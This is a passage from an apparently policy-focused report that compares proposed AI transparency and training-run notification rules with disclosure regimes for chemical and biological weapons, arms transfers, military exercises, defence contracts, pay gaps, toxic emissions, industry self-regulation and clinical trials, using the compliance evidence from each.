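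If complying with SB 53 takes roughly ten full-time employees at $400,000 each, it costs $4 million a year. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that owes the full set of duties, and 0.02% for one with $20 billion. A smaller frontier developer mainly has to publish a page of basic facts at release and report critical incidents. The real cost could be several times higher if lawyers review every sentence, but it would still be small compared with the cost of the chips.

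Some likely opponents have accepted mandatory disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which adds yearly audits. The law's revenue test exempts most start-ups from those audits, so OpenAI is unlikely to have backed it to burden smaller rivals. Its support is better evidence that the duties are affordable than that they are strict.

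## What do transparency regimes in defence show?

AI disclosure rules are too new, and cover too few companies, to test whether a legal duty produces better reports than a voluntary code. Defence has much longer records. Since the 1980s, governments have told each other about laboratories, chemical plants, arms sales and military exercises, under both treaties and political commitments. Two subjects have both a binding scheme and a similar non-binding one.

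### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, obliges its 193 members to declare civilian plants that handle chemicals useful for making weapons. It sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different thresholds that reflect how the chemicals are used. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents with very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

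| List | Example | A state must declare a plant above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams a year, for research laboratories | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |

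A plant that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene a year therefore appears in a declaration but gets no routine inspections. This resembles the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend for AI. For Schedule 2 chemicals, a plant counts if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years, so its owner can't avoid being counted by cutting output for a year.

States send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the main yearly deadline is 31 March. OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counts 83 states that had declared activities for 2024 by the end of May 2025. Of these, 69 (83%) had sent at least part of their declaration on time. But this count left out states that hadn't yet reported. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) raises the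 total for 2024 to 90, which lowers the on-time rate to 77%. For 2025, 66 states with something to declare met the deadline, three fewer than the year before.

Nobody fines states for declaring late, but OPCW staff contacted eight that had declared activities for 2023 and then sent nothing for 2024. Seven more states declared between June 2025 and the following March, with Kuwait a full year late. OPCW doesn't name the eight it contacted, so the letters may not explain all seven late declarations, but checking against the previous year's list is an easy way to find missing reports.

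The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors and does not require its members to make declarations. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, defensive research, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. The reports are politically binding, but a state that does not submit one faces no penalty.

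According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025), returns rose from 17 in 1987 to 105 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. The convention had a little over 100 members in the mid-1980s and has nearly 190 now, so participation rose from about one state in six to about three in five, even without penalties for failing to file. An electronic filing platform, which the United Nations says has been available since 2019, may have helped.

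### Why the simple comparison misleads

By the end of March 2026, 101 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members (52%) had sent a declaration for 2024, including 11 with nothing to declare. On these figures, the voluntary biological scheme looks better, with a return rate of about 60%.

But the two schemes' reporting rates aren't directly comparable, because different states are expected to report. Most members of the chemical convention that file nothing have no plants above the thresholds and don't have to submit an empty form, whereas every member of the biological convention is meant to submit a return. It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI by comparing the share of all AI companies that file under California's law with the share of signatories that report under a voluntary code.

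OPCW inspectors can compare a declaration with the plant it describes, whereas a biological return usually goes unchecked. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists doubts about whether returns are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many of the returns. Each state chooses whether to publish its own return. CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, suggests that some states may not bother to file because it is unclear what the returns achieve.

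The Soviet Union is the worst case. It took part in the first exchange in 1987, but its return left out the huge secret biological weapons programme it was running. That return would still have counted as a success in the participation rate.

Inspection doesn't guarantee honesty either. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but for the next decade the OPCW's experts kept finding gaps and never accepted the declaration as complete. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, whether or not the site has been declared, but none has done so. Governments seem to find it too confrontational. An AI regulator that was afraid to use its powers would have the same problem.

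The chemical regime gets better information than the biological one, but comparing the two doesn't show how much of the difference is due to legal force. The OPCW has inspectors and around 500 staff, while the biological convention has a support unit of about four people. Making the biological returns legally binding without adding staff might change very little.

### Two schemes for reporting arms sales

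Arms trade reporting is a cleaner test, because its two schemes, one voluntary and one binding, cover nearly the same weapons and neither has inspectors or penalties. The UN Register of Conventional Arms has asked all UN members since 1991 to report their imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapon, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, makes a similar yearly report compulsory for its members and adds small arms.

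On 27 August 2026, Nijs presented the treaty's members with the secretariat's totals for arms transfers made in 2025 (*Status of Reporting*, 2026).

| | Arms Trade Treaty | UN Register |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on members | Voluntary |
| States expected to report | 115 | 193 |
| Reports by late August 2026 | 70 (61%) | 72 (37%) |
| Public access | 30% of reports closed to the public | All reports public |

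The voluntary scheme received two more reports than the binding one, but from a much larger group of states, so its reporting rate was about 24 percentage points lower. Some of that gap reflects selection rather than legal force, since a government willing to join a treaty on the arms trade was probably more willing to report in the first place.

The Register's figures show how large that selection may be. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) found that 68 states had reported to the Register for 2024 by early October 2025. Of these, 62 were treaty members, about 54% of the UN members that had joined. Only six of the roughly 80 UN members outside the treaty reported, or 8%, although both groups faced the same voluntary request. Joining the treaty may have led states to start collecting the data, or states that already collected it may have been more likely to join.

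A third explanation is that, since 2022, a state filing its treaty report has been able to tick a box that lets the UN use the same information for the Register. For 2025, 41 of the 70 treaty reports came with that permission. When UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022) asked whether the Register was dying, only 40 states had reported to it by the end of August, compared with more than 120 twenty years earlier. Four years later, the count at the same time of year was 72. The 41 treaty reports exceed this increase of 32, so they could account for the whole recovery.

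This is encouraging for AI disclosure. A developer that has already sent the European Commission a compute estimate could tick a box to allow it to be shared with another government. Joining the voluntary scheme would take almost no extra work, because the binding rule would already have required the estimate.

### Does a duty without penalties decay?

According to the Stimson Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges*, compliance with the Arms Trade Treaty's annual reporting requirement has fallen steadily since reporting began. If that is right, a legal duty to report gradually becomes voluntary in practice when states face no consequences for failing to do so. The table gives Nijs's figures for selected years.

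| Year of the arms transfers | Reports due | Received by the next treaty conference | Received by August 2026 | On time | Closed to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% | 49% | 8% |
| 2017 | 89 | 54% | 75% | 42% | 15% |
| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 75% | 44% | 35% |
| 2022 | 110 | 58% | 73% | 35% | 33% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% | 44% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% | 41% | 30% |

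The third column allows a fairer comparison between years than the fourth, because it measures each year's reporting after roughly the same amount of time. It shows that reporting fell sharply in the first two years and has since stayed between 54% and 64%. The share on time has also moved up and down without a clear trend since 2016. The fourth column falls from 87% to 61%, but states have had ten years to send overdue reports for 2015 and only a few months for 2025.

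New members explain part of the early drop. The number of states that had to report nearly doubled in ten years, and the newer members reported less reliably than the founders. Stohl and Bramlett found that, of the 53 states that reported for 2015, 49 had also reported for 2023 and 44 for 2024. Another 23 members had never sent a required report, and 17 of those were among the world's poorest countries or small island states. For most of these governments, a shortage of staff seems a more likely reason than a wish to hide arms sales.

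The evidence that reporting decays is therefore weaker than it first looks. Under a duty without penalties, reporting settled at a level where about two in five reports are missing each summer, and some of those arrive later. That is poor compliance for a treaty obligation, but large AI developers have less excuse than a small island government for failing to report, and should do better.

Public access to the reports declined more clearly than reporting itself. The treaty lets a state restrict its report to other members, and the proportion of states doing so rose from 8% to about a third before levelling off. About 50 reports for 2025 are open to the public, roughly the same number as for 2015, even though nearly twice as many states now have to report. States could meet their legal duty and still tell the public less. Under the American state laws, a developer can similarly publish every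 required document but redact more of it each year.

In some cases the voluntary scheme is now more open than the binding one. Stohl and Bramlett name ten states, including Brazil and China, that withheld their 2024 treaty reports from the public but disclosed transfers from the same year in the UN Register. The Register covers less, and a state may be willing to publish its tank exports but not its rifle sales.

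The number of participating states also doesn't show which ones are missing. By October 2025 neither the United States nor Russia, both outside the treaty, had reported to the Register for 2024. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that they supplied about half of the world's major arms exports in 2020–24. France, another leading exporter, had not yet sent its treaty report for 2024. A scheme's participation rate can rise while the public learns less, for example if ten small states join and one large one leaves. For AI, it would be better to weight participation by training compute, if enough developers disclosed it.

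### Exercises just under the threshold

Military exercises are the closest defence equivalent of a training run, because they are large, planned events that worry the neighbours before they happen. The Vienna Document, which the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) last revised in 2011, is a politically binding agreement on announcing them. Its main thresholds for ground exercises are:

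| Duty | Troops | Tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the other states 42 days ahead | 9,000 | 250 |
| Invite observers | 13,000 | 300 |

Reaching either number in a row is enough. There are also thresholds for artillery, armoured vehicles and landings by sea or parachute.

In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad. They announced 12,700 troops, about 10,200 of them in Belarus and the rest in Russia. At 13,000, they would have had to invite observers from every OSCE state. Western governments didn't believe the figure they announced. Germany's defence minister predicted more than 100,000 troops, and outside estimates after the exercise were still several times the official figure.

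Much of the gap came from what each side counted. Russia held other drills in the same weeks, with airborne troops, the Northern Fleet and other forces, and Western officials counted these as parts of one large exercise. Russia replied that they were separate activities with their own commanders and that Zapad itself was within the limits. It accused NATO of stirring up fear and pointed out that Belarus had invited observers from neighbouring countries anyway. NATO objected that those visits offered less access than the Vienna Document requires.

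Russia had an argument, because the document counts forces "under a single operational command" and a government that sets its own command structure can decide how many exercises it is holding. An innocent explanation is harder to accept given the next Zapad, in 2021, when Belarus announced 12,800 troops on its territory, again just below 13,000, while Russia put the whole exercise at up to 200,000.

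The Vienna Document has other gaps. A state doesn't have to give 42 days' notice of an exercise if its own troops aren't warned in advance, and Russia often held such "snap" exercises. The rules also don't apply east of the Urals, so they didn't cover most of Vostok 2018, for which Russia claimed about 300,000 troops. A state can demand that another explain unusual military activity within 48 hours, but it can't compel an answer. Ukraine used that procedure in February 2022, but Russia didn't answer and invaded later that month.

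Still, the lower threshold gave other governments an official number to challenge in 2017, because Zapad was above 9,000 troops. If the only threshold had been 13,000, they might have had nothing in writing.

### How a developer could split a training run

Suppose a developer wants to use 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP on one model, and the law requires notice of any "training run" above 10^26. The developer could avoid giving notice by training the model in three stages of 8 × 10^25, each with its own project name and manager. Each stage would start from the parameters that the last one produced, so the final model would be about as good as one trained in a single run.

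The remedy is to count compute by model instead of by run. If the total carries over with the parameters from one stage to the next, the developer crosses the threshold a quarter of the way through the second stage. California's law already counts this way for stages trained by the same developer.

Splitting training between companies is harder to deal with. A laboratory could do the first stage and pass the parameters to a partner for the second. Under SB 53, each company counts only its own compute, so possibly neither would qualify as a frontier developer. A rule that added up all the compute behind the parameters, whoever paid for it, would cover the pair. The second company would need to know the first one's total, which is another reason to make developers disclose it.

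Running the three parts side by side is less attractive. An army that splits one exercise into three still trains all its soldiers, but a developer that splits one training run into three gets three weaker models. If training methods become about three times as efficient each year, a model trained with a third of the compute is roughly a year behind. Merging the three models might recover some of the loss, which is a reason to prefer the European Commission's rule for merged models to the outside experts' looser one.

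A developer can also keep a run just below the threshold, as Zapad's planners appeared to do with their exercise. A run planned at 9.7 × 10^25 gives up almost no capability compared with one at 10^26. A regulator notified only of runs above the threshold would not see that several companies had chosen the same suspicious figure, but it would if confidential notices started at 3 × 10^25. If officials could also ask questions about a random sample of all notified runs, instead of only those above 10^26, companies would gain less by staying just below the threshold.

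OSCE states also agreed in 2012 that a state with no military exercise above the thresholds in a given year should announce one major exercise below them. An AI version could require every company above a certain research budget to report its largest training run of the year, whatever its size. Officials would then know roughly how large the biggest runs were, even if the legal threshold had become outdated.

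None of these remedies helps if a company does not report a training run at all. Catching the omission depends on whether outsiders can detect the run, which is a separate technical problem.

### British defence contracts

The British government replaced a voluntary arrangement with a legal one in the same industry, so comparing the two avoids some of the differences between states that complicate the other cases. When the Ministry of Defence buys a submarine or a fighter jet, often only one company can supply it, and without competition the ministry needs to know what the work costs. From 1968 it used rules agreed between government and industry, known as the Yellow Book, which set a formula for profit and relied on suppliers to share their cost figures.

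In 2011 Lord Currie, an economist, reviewed this arrangement for the ministry and recommended replacing it with statutory rules. He thought it left the ministry knowing much less than its suppliers and gave suppliers too little reason to become more efficient. The Defence Reform Act 2014 then created a regulator, the Single Source Regulations Office, and a regime that covers most non-competitive defence contracts worth at least £5 million.

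A supplier has to file its first reports within a month of signing a contract. These reports cover how the parties arrived at the price and when later reports are due. The scheme has two cost thresholds, with a heavier duty above the higher one. Contracts above £50 million, ten times the lower threshold, originally also required quarterly reports. If a supplier doesn't file, or files an inadequate report, the ministry can issue a compliance notice and then a financial penalty.

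The regulator's yearly compliance reviews are a particularly useful model for AI because the regulator checks separately whether reports are on time and whether they are complete and correct. In the early years, many suppliers were late or made mistakes, even though the duty was binding and the companies were large and used to government paperwork. The regulator could give them specific errors to correct. An AI office that only counted filings would record similar late or flawed submissions as compliant.

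Even so, nobody can say exactly how much the law improved reporting, because no regulator kept comparable figures under the Yellow Book, when suppliers had no statutory duty to report. Governments could avoid repeating this mistake with AI by measuring voluntary disclosures consistently before new duties begin.

The ministry is also the customer, which gives it an advantage that most AI regulators lack. A defence supplier that annoys it risks losing the next contract. Governments buy AI services too, but the largest developers earn most of their money elsewhere.

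### Notice of training runs between states

Governments could tell each other about large training runs as they do about military exercises and missile tests. Most proposals go further, and several of those in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban the largest runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A 2023 workshop organised by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab drew up a less demanding list of confidence-building measures for AI, including hotlines, incident sharing and joint safety testing, but these mostly concern finished models and emergencies rather than training runs.

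A duty to give notice, without any limit on the size of the run, would fall between the two. The nearest precedent is the 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and landing area, but no technical details. When Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. This suggests that a narrow exchange that protects both sides from a dangerous misunderstanding can survive when a more ambitious one fails.

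An agreement on training runs could borrow from several of these schemes:

| Feature | Borrowed from | Version for training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice | Vienna Document | 42 days before a run above 10^26 FLOP |
| Minimal content | 1988 missile agreement | Start date, country and expected compute, with no model design |
| A lower threshold for reporting than for checks | Chemical Weapons Convention | Notice from 3 × 10^25 FLOP, questions or visits for larger runs |
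| Right to an explanation | Vienna Document | A reply within a few days |
| Follow-up of missing reports | OPCW | A small secretariat that compares each year's notices with the last |

Forty-two days' notice is realistic because developers reserve chips months in advance. The agreement would also need very few members. Small states account for many of the missing reports under the Arms Trade Treaty, but they don't train frontier models. Notices exchanged between the United States and China alone would cover most of the largest runs.

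A notice could make a race worse, because a government that learns of a rival's record run might tell its own companies to start a larger one. Military exercises differ in this respect, since the main fear there is a surprise attack. But secrecy also feeds races. The lack of full observation at the Zapad exercise in 2017 left governments with estimates ranging from 12,700 troops to more than 100,000, and military planners tend to prepare for the higher figure. Notices would therefore be more useful if both sides exaggerate each other's progress than if they underestimate it.

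The analogy with defence also fails in three more serious ways, the first of which is visibility. Satellites can detect tanks and missile launches, so a state that lies about them risks exposure. They can detect a data centre, but not whether its chips are training one enormous model or answering millions of customers, so a false notice about a training run would carry much less risk of exposure.

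Training runs also differ from military exercises because private companies conduct them. An army knows how many soldiers it is sending to an exercise, but a government knows about a training run only if the company tells it. Any agreement between states would therefore have to begin with domestic reporting. The chemical convention solved this problem by requiring each member to pass a law that obliges companies to report to the government, such as Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996. No American law now requires companies to report their training runs, so the United States couldn't reliably keep a promise to notify China. Companies' notices to the European Commission would also miss models kept off the EU market.

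Finally, AI changes far faster than these regimes do. Members of the biological convention last changed their reporting forms in 2011, and only slightly, according to a speaker at a 2025 United Nations meeting. A working group was still examining transparency measures in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The Vienna Document was also last revised in 2011, because any revision needs the agreement of all 57 states. At fourfold growth a year, the compute used to train notable AI models grew by a factor of about 67 million between 2011 and 2024.

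The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects within 90 days. Members first used it to add chemicals to the schedules in 2019, after an attack in England with a Novichok nerve agent that the schedules didn't cover. By then the convention had been in force for 22 years. A compute threshold would need review far more often, about once a year.

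## What do disclosure rules in other sectors show?

Governments have long required or encouraged companies to disclose facts they would rather keep quiet, such as pay gaps, toxic emissions and disappointing drug trials. When Britain replaced a voluntary scheme with a law, the number of companies reporting rose from a handful to about 10,000. Compliance with other disclosure laws has been much lower, and the difference seems to depend largely on whether anyone pursues companies that don't file.

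### UK gender pay reporting

In September 2011 the British government launched Think, Act, Report, which encouraged employers to look for pay differences between men and women, act on them and report their progress. Ministers could have used the Equality Act 2010 to compel private companies to publish their figures, but tried a voluntary scheme first. Doyle Clayton's *Voluntary Gender Pay Gap Reporting Not Working* (2014) reports that more than 200 firms had signed up after three years, but only four had published anything about their pay gap. Two of the four, Tesco and AstraZeneca, gave only general statistics. The firms that published nothing about their pay gap had not necessarily broken a promise, because a company could take part by describing its policies or the make-up of its workforce.

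The law that followed took effect in April 2017 and covers employers with 250 or more staff. As Close the Gap's *A Road to Change?* (2018) sets out, each employer has to publish its mean and median pay gaps, its bonus gap, and the proportions of men and women who get bonuses and who fall in each quarter of the pay scale. Employers enter the figures on a government website. Private companies had to file by 4 April 2018.

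| Date | Employers that had published pay figures |
|---|---|
| August 2014, voluntary scheme | 4 of more than 200 signatories (under 2%) |
| Early March 2018, a month before the first legal deadline | About one in six of those covered |
| 4 April 2018, the deadline | Roughly 85% |
| Summer 2018 | 100% |

The March figure comes from *Gender pay gap reports published by only a fraction of companies* (Hinks, 2018). About 1,500 employers missed the deadline. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the law, wrote to them and threatened court action, and they filed within months, so it didn't have to fine anyone.

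The government also tested whether better letters would make employers file sooner, in a randomised trial with about 7,000 employers that hadn't yet registered on the website (Hacohen and Gibbons, 2020, *Encouraging compliance with the gender pay gap regulations*). Some got a plain letter with instructions. Others got extra guidance, in some cases with a message that thousands of employers had already registered or that the public prefers honesty. Ten weeks later, only 2.6% of those who got the plain letter had published their figures, and the other letters did no better. The deadline evidently mattered much more than the wording, and Hacohen and Gibbons suggest that employers already knew what to do and saw no reason to attract bad publicity early.

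The 100% figure depends on which employers counted as covered. In the three weeks between the trial's two measurements, its sample shrank by 252 employers because more companies had told the government that the law didn't apply to them. But the government had started with its own list of about 10,000 likely employers, so a company that wanted to be taken off had to say so. Under the American AI laws, a developer that thinks it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone.

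In March 2020, less than two weeks before the deadline, the government suspended enforcement because of the pandemic, which created an accidental test of its effect. Only about half of employers filed on time that year. The drop overstates the effect of suspending enforcement, because some employers were too busy with the crisis to file. But many of those that missed the deadline must have nearly finished their calculations when enforcement was suspended, and publishing them would have taken little work.

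### Did publishing the figures change pay?

Researchers can estimate the law's effect by comparing employers just above and just below the size threshold. Employers with 260 staff are very similar to those with 240, except that only the larger ones have to publish. Suppose the average pay gap falls from 18% to 15% among employers just above the threshold, and from 18% to 16.5% among those just below it. Without the law, the gap in the first group would probably also have fallen by 1.5 percentage points, so the law's effect is the other 1.5 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

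Using this approach, the economist Jack Blundell estimated in 2021 that the law had narrowed the gap at covered employers by about 1.6 percentage points. Later work by Emma Duchini, Blundell and colleagues estimated that it had closed 19% of the gap. Both studies found that the narrowing came mainly from slower pay growth for men rather than faster growth for women.

So disclosure changed behaviour, but companies improved the published figure in the easiest way. AI developers might do the same. If a law made them publish the number of dangerous behaviours found in testing, they could lower that number by testing less.

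Estimates from employers near the threshold are less informative about the very largest companies, and too few developers train models near 10^26 operations for anyone to repeat this study for AI.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A plant has to report its releases of a listed chemical if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in one year, makes or processes 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of the chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports for every plant.

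The EPA's reporting thresholds for toxic chemicals are based on how much of a chemical a plant handles rather than how much escapes, so a plant that handles enough has to report even if it releases very little. A compute threshold also covers harmless models. The EPA later set much lower thresholds for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, including 10 pounds for mercury. The 2023 executive order on AI similarly set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

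Investors reacted to the Toxics Release Inventory. James Hamilton, a political economist, found that listed companies lost an average of about $4 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the chemical industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. It is unclear how much the Inventory contributed to that drop, because other environmental laws became stricter in the same years and nobody had comparable figures from before the Inventory began. Plants also mostly estimate their own emissions. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later compared the reports with air monitor readings and found that, for some chemicals, the measured drop was smaller than the reported one.

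Some plants that should have reported didn't. Hamilton and John Brehm studied non-filers in Minnesota and concluded that ignorance of the rule explained more of the non-filing than deliberate evasion did. Such ignorance is less likely among the largest AI developers, which have many lawyers, but a new laboratory could easily miss a duty that depends on counting its operations in a particular way.

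### A voluntary target for the same chemicals

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut releases of 17 priority chemicals further than the law required. Its 33/50 programme aimed to reduce national releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) reports that the EPA invited about 8,100 companies, starting with the 600 largest emitters. About 1,300 joined, or 16%. Those companies produced over 60% of the 1988 emissions, so the low participation rate understated the programme's importance.

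Companies that joined didn't have to set a numerical target, and they could leave without penalty. In return they got certificates and good publicity.

The EPA announced that it had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. However, it sent the first invitation about halfway through the six years since 1988, and the total also included companies that never joined.

Vidovic and Khanna looked for the programme's own effect by comparing plants within participating companies. A company counted as a member even if only one of its plants had joined, so member companies often owned both plants that had joined and plants that hadn't. In a sample of 2,034 plants, emissions fell over the period, but joining made no detectable difference. Other economists compared a wider set of plants and found an effect, so the question isn't settled.

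The researchers could run this test only because the Inventory required every large plant to report, whether or not it had joined the programme. If the EPA had relied on members' progress reports, it would have had no figures for non-members, and members would have been tempted to exaggerate. Vidovic and Khanna cite evidence that American companies exaggerated when they voluntarily reported cuts in greenhouse gases. A mandatory report of basic facts can make a voluntary programme much easier to judge. If signatories of an AI safety code and other developers all had to publish the same few figures, outsiders could check whether the two groups behave differently.

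### Responsible Care and who joined it

The chemical industry set up its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster had damaged the reputation of every chemical company, including those with good safety records. The industry's main American trade association required its members to adopt more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistently ignoring the rules but had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

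King and Lenox tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production, then compared the prediction with the emissions it reported. In 1990 the members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more than similar companies. Companies with poor records probably had more to gain from being seen as members.

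Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the programme may not have been the cause, because the companies that joined were different to begin with. A simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is if the dirtiest companies join because they find it hard to clean up, and better than it is if companies join because they were about to clean up anyway.

Researchers have tried three ways to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joins.

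King and Lenox compared each company with itself to see whether its pace changed after it joined or left. This controls for permanent differences between companies, and the harmful effect was no longer statistically significant. But the method uses only companies that changed status, and membership in their data grew only from 130 to 160. With so few changes, the test could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

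To test whether joining the Responsible Care programme makes plants cleaner, economists can use an outside reason for joining, which they call an instrument. A draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work, but the pressure has no direct effect on a Dow plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner when their owners join for such reasons, the improvement can be attributed to the programme. The method fails if Dow learns something in New Jersey that also makes it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

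The draft found that members' plants did not reduce pollution relative to their size, and some versions of the analysis found a 7% to 9% increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution. The final study, published in 2013 with more plants, found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The figure depends on the method and the sample, but neither version supports the claim that the programme reduced pollution.

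From 2005, members of a voluntary pollution abatement program in the chemical industry had to get outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

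Andrew King has argued that self-regulation usually needs outside pressure and an impartial check on compliance to succeed, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* But Responsible Care's certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the right management system, and the programme set no limit on emissions. The Illinois AI law has a similar weakness, since its auditor checks whether a developer followed a framework that the developer wrote.

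Two findings are more favourable to the programme. King and Lenox found that non-members began improving faster after it started, perhaps because activists and regulators turned their attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members hides a benefit of the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its staff, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Voluntary codes may therefore work better for risks that companies already want to avoid, such as the theft of an AI developer's model parameters.

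### Clinical trial results

A drug company that publishes only its successful trials makes its drugs look better than they are. A 2007 US law tries to prevent this. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the organisation responsible for a trial must register it on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must also post the results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the trial's main result. The law covers most trials of drugs and medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), except the earliest and smallest.

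The closest AI equivalent of registering a clinical trial is a run notification, and the closest equivalent of posting the trial's results is a transparency report. Registration makes a trial's existence public before anyone knows whether the results will be embarrassing. Outsiders can also see which results are missing and calculate a compliance rate.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, measured compliance among trials due to report under detailed rules that came fully into effect in January 2018. According to Health Exec's *More than half of clinical studies fail to post results*, they found that 1,722 of the 4,209 trials due by September 2019 (41%) had posted results on time. Another 964 had posted late, bringing the total that had reported to 64%, and 1,523 had posted nothing. Compliance hadn't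 improved since July 2018.

DeVito and colleagues thought that weak enforcement was the likely reason. The law allows large fines. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the maximum at $14,724 per study per day, so a sponsor that ignored a formal notice for a year could owe about $5.4 million for one trial. But the FDA didn't issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By then it had sent only a few dozen preliminary warnings, though most recipients posted their results soon afterwards.

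*FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to make results public for more than 3,000 trials. The FDA's analysis found that 29.6% of trials probably covered by the law had no results, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. That is lower than the 36% missing in 2019, but the FDA looked at a different set of trials, many of which had had more time to report. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026). Because the register is public, anyone can check whether the reminders worked by counting how many of the 3,000 trials now have results.

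Even this weakly enforced duty may have achieved something. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that British universities had registered on the American website, almost none of which the law covered. In October 2020, about 10% of those due to report had results there. The gap between 10% and 64% exaggerates the law's effect, because some universities had probably published their results elsewhere. In the American data, companies reported more reliably than universities and other non-industry sponsors. Sponsors with many trials did better than those with few, presumably because they had staff whose job was to file results. This suggests that large AI developers would comply more often than the average trial sponsor.

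### The journals that refused unregistered trials

The biggest early success in trial registration came from medical journals. A 1997 US law already required researchers to register trials of drugs for serious diseases, but many didn't comply. In 2004 a group of leading journals, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, announced that its members would publish only registered trials. From July 2005, researchers had to register new trials before enrolling patients, and they had until September to register trials already under way.

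Deborah Zarin, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, and her colleagues counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73% in five months. New registrations rose from about 30 a week to about 220. Other pressures were growing, including lawsuits against drug companies over hidden results, but the rise coincided so closely with the journals' deadline that their policy was almost certainly the main cause.

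The journals had no legal power, but publication in a top journal can make a researcher's career and help a company sell a drug. The sanction was also automatic in principle, because an editor could ask for the registration number without having to investigate or go to court.

Editors were less strict than their policy. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that only 46% of 323 trials published in 2008 had been adequately registered, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear statement of its main outcome measure. More than a quarter were not registered at all. The sanction also doesn't affect a company that doesn't want to publish. A journal can require registration at the start of a trial, but it can't make anyone submit a failed trial for publication, so a law was still needed to require the posting of results.

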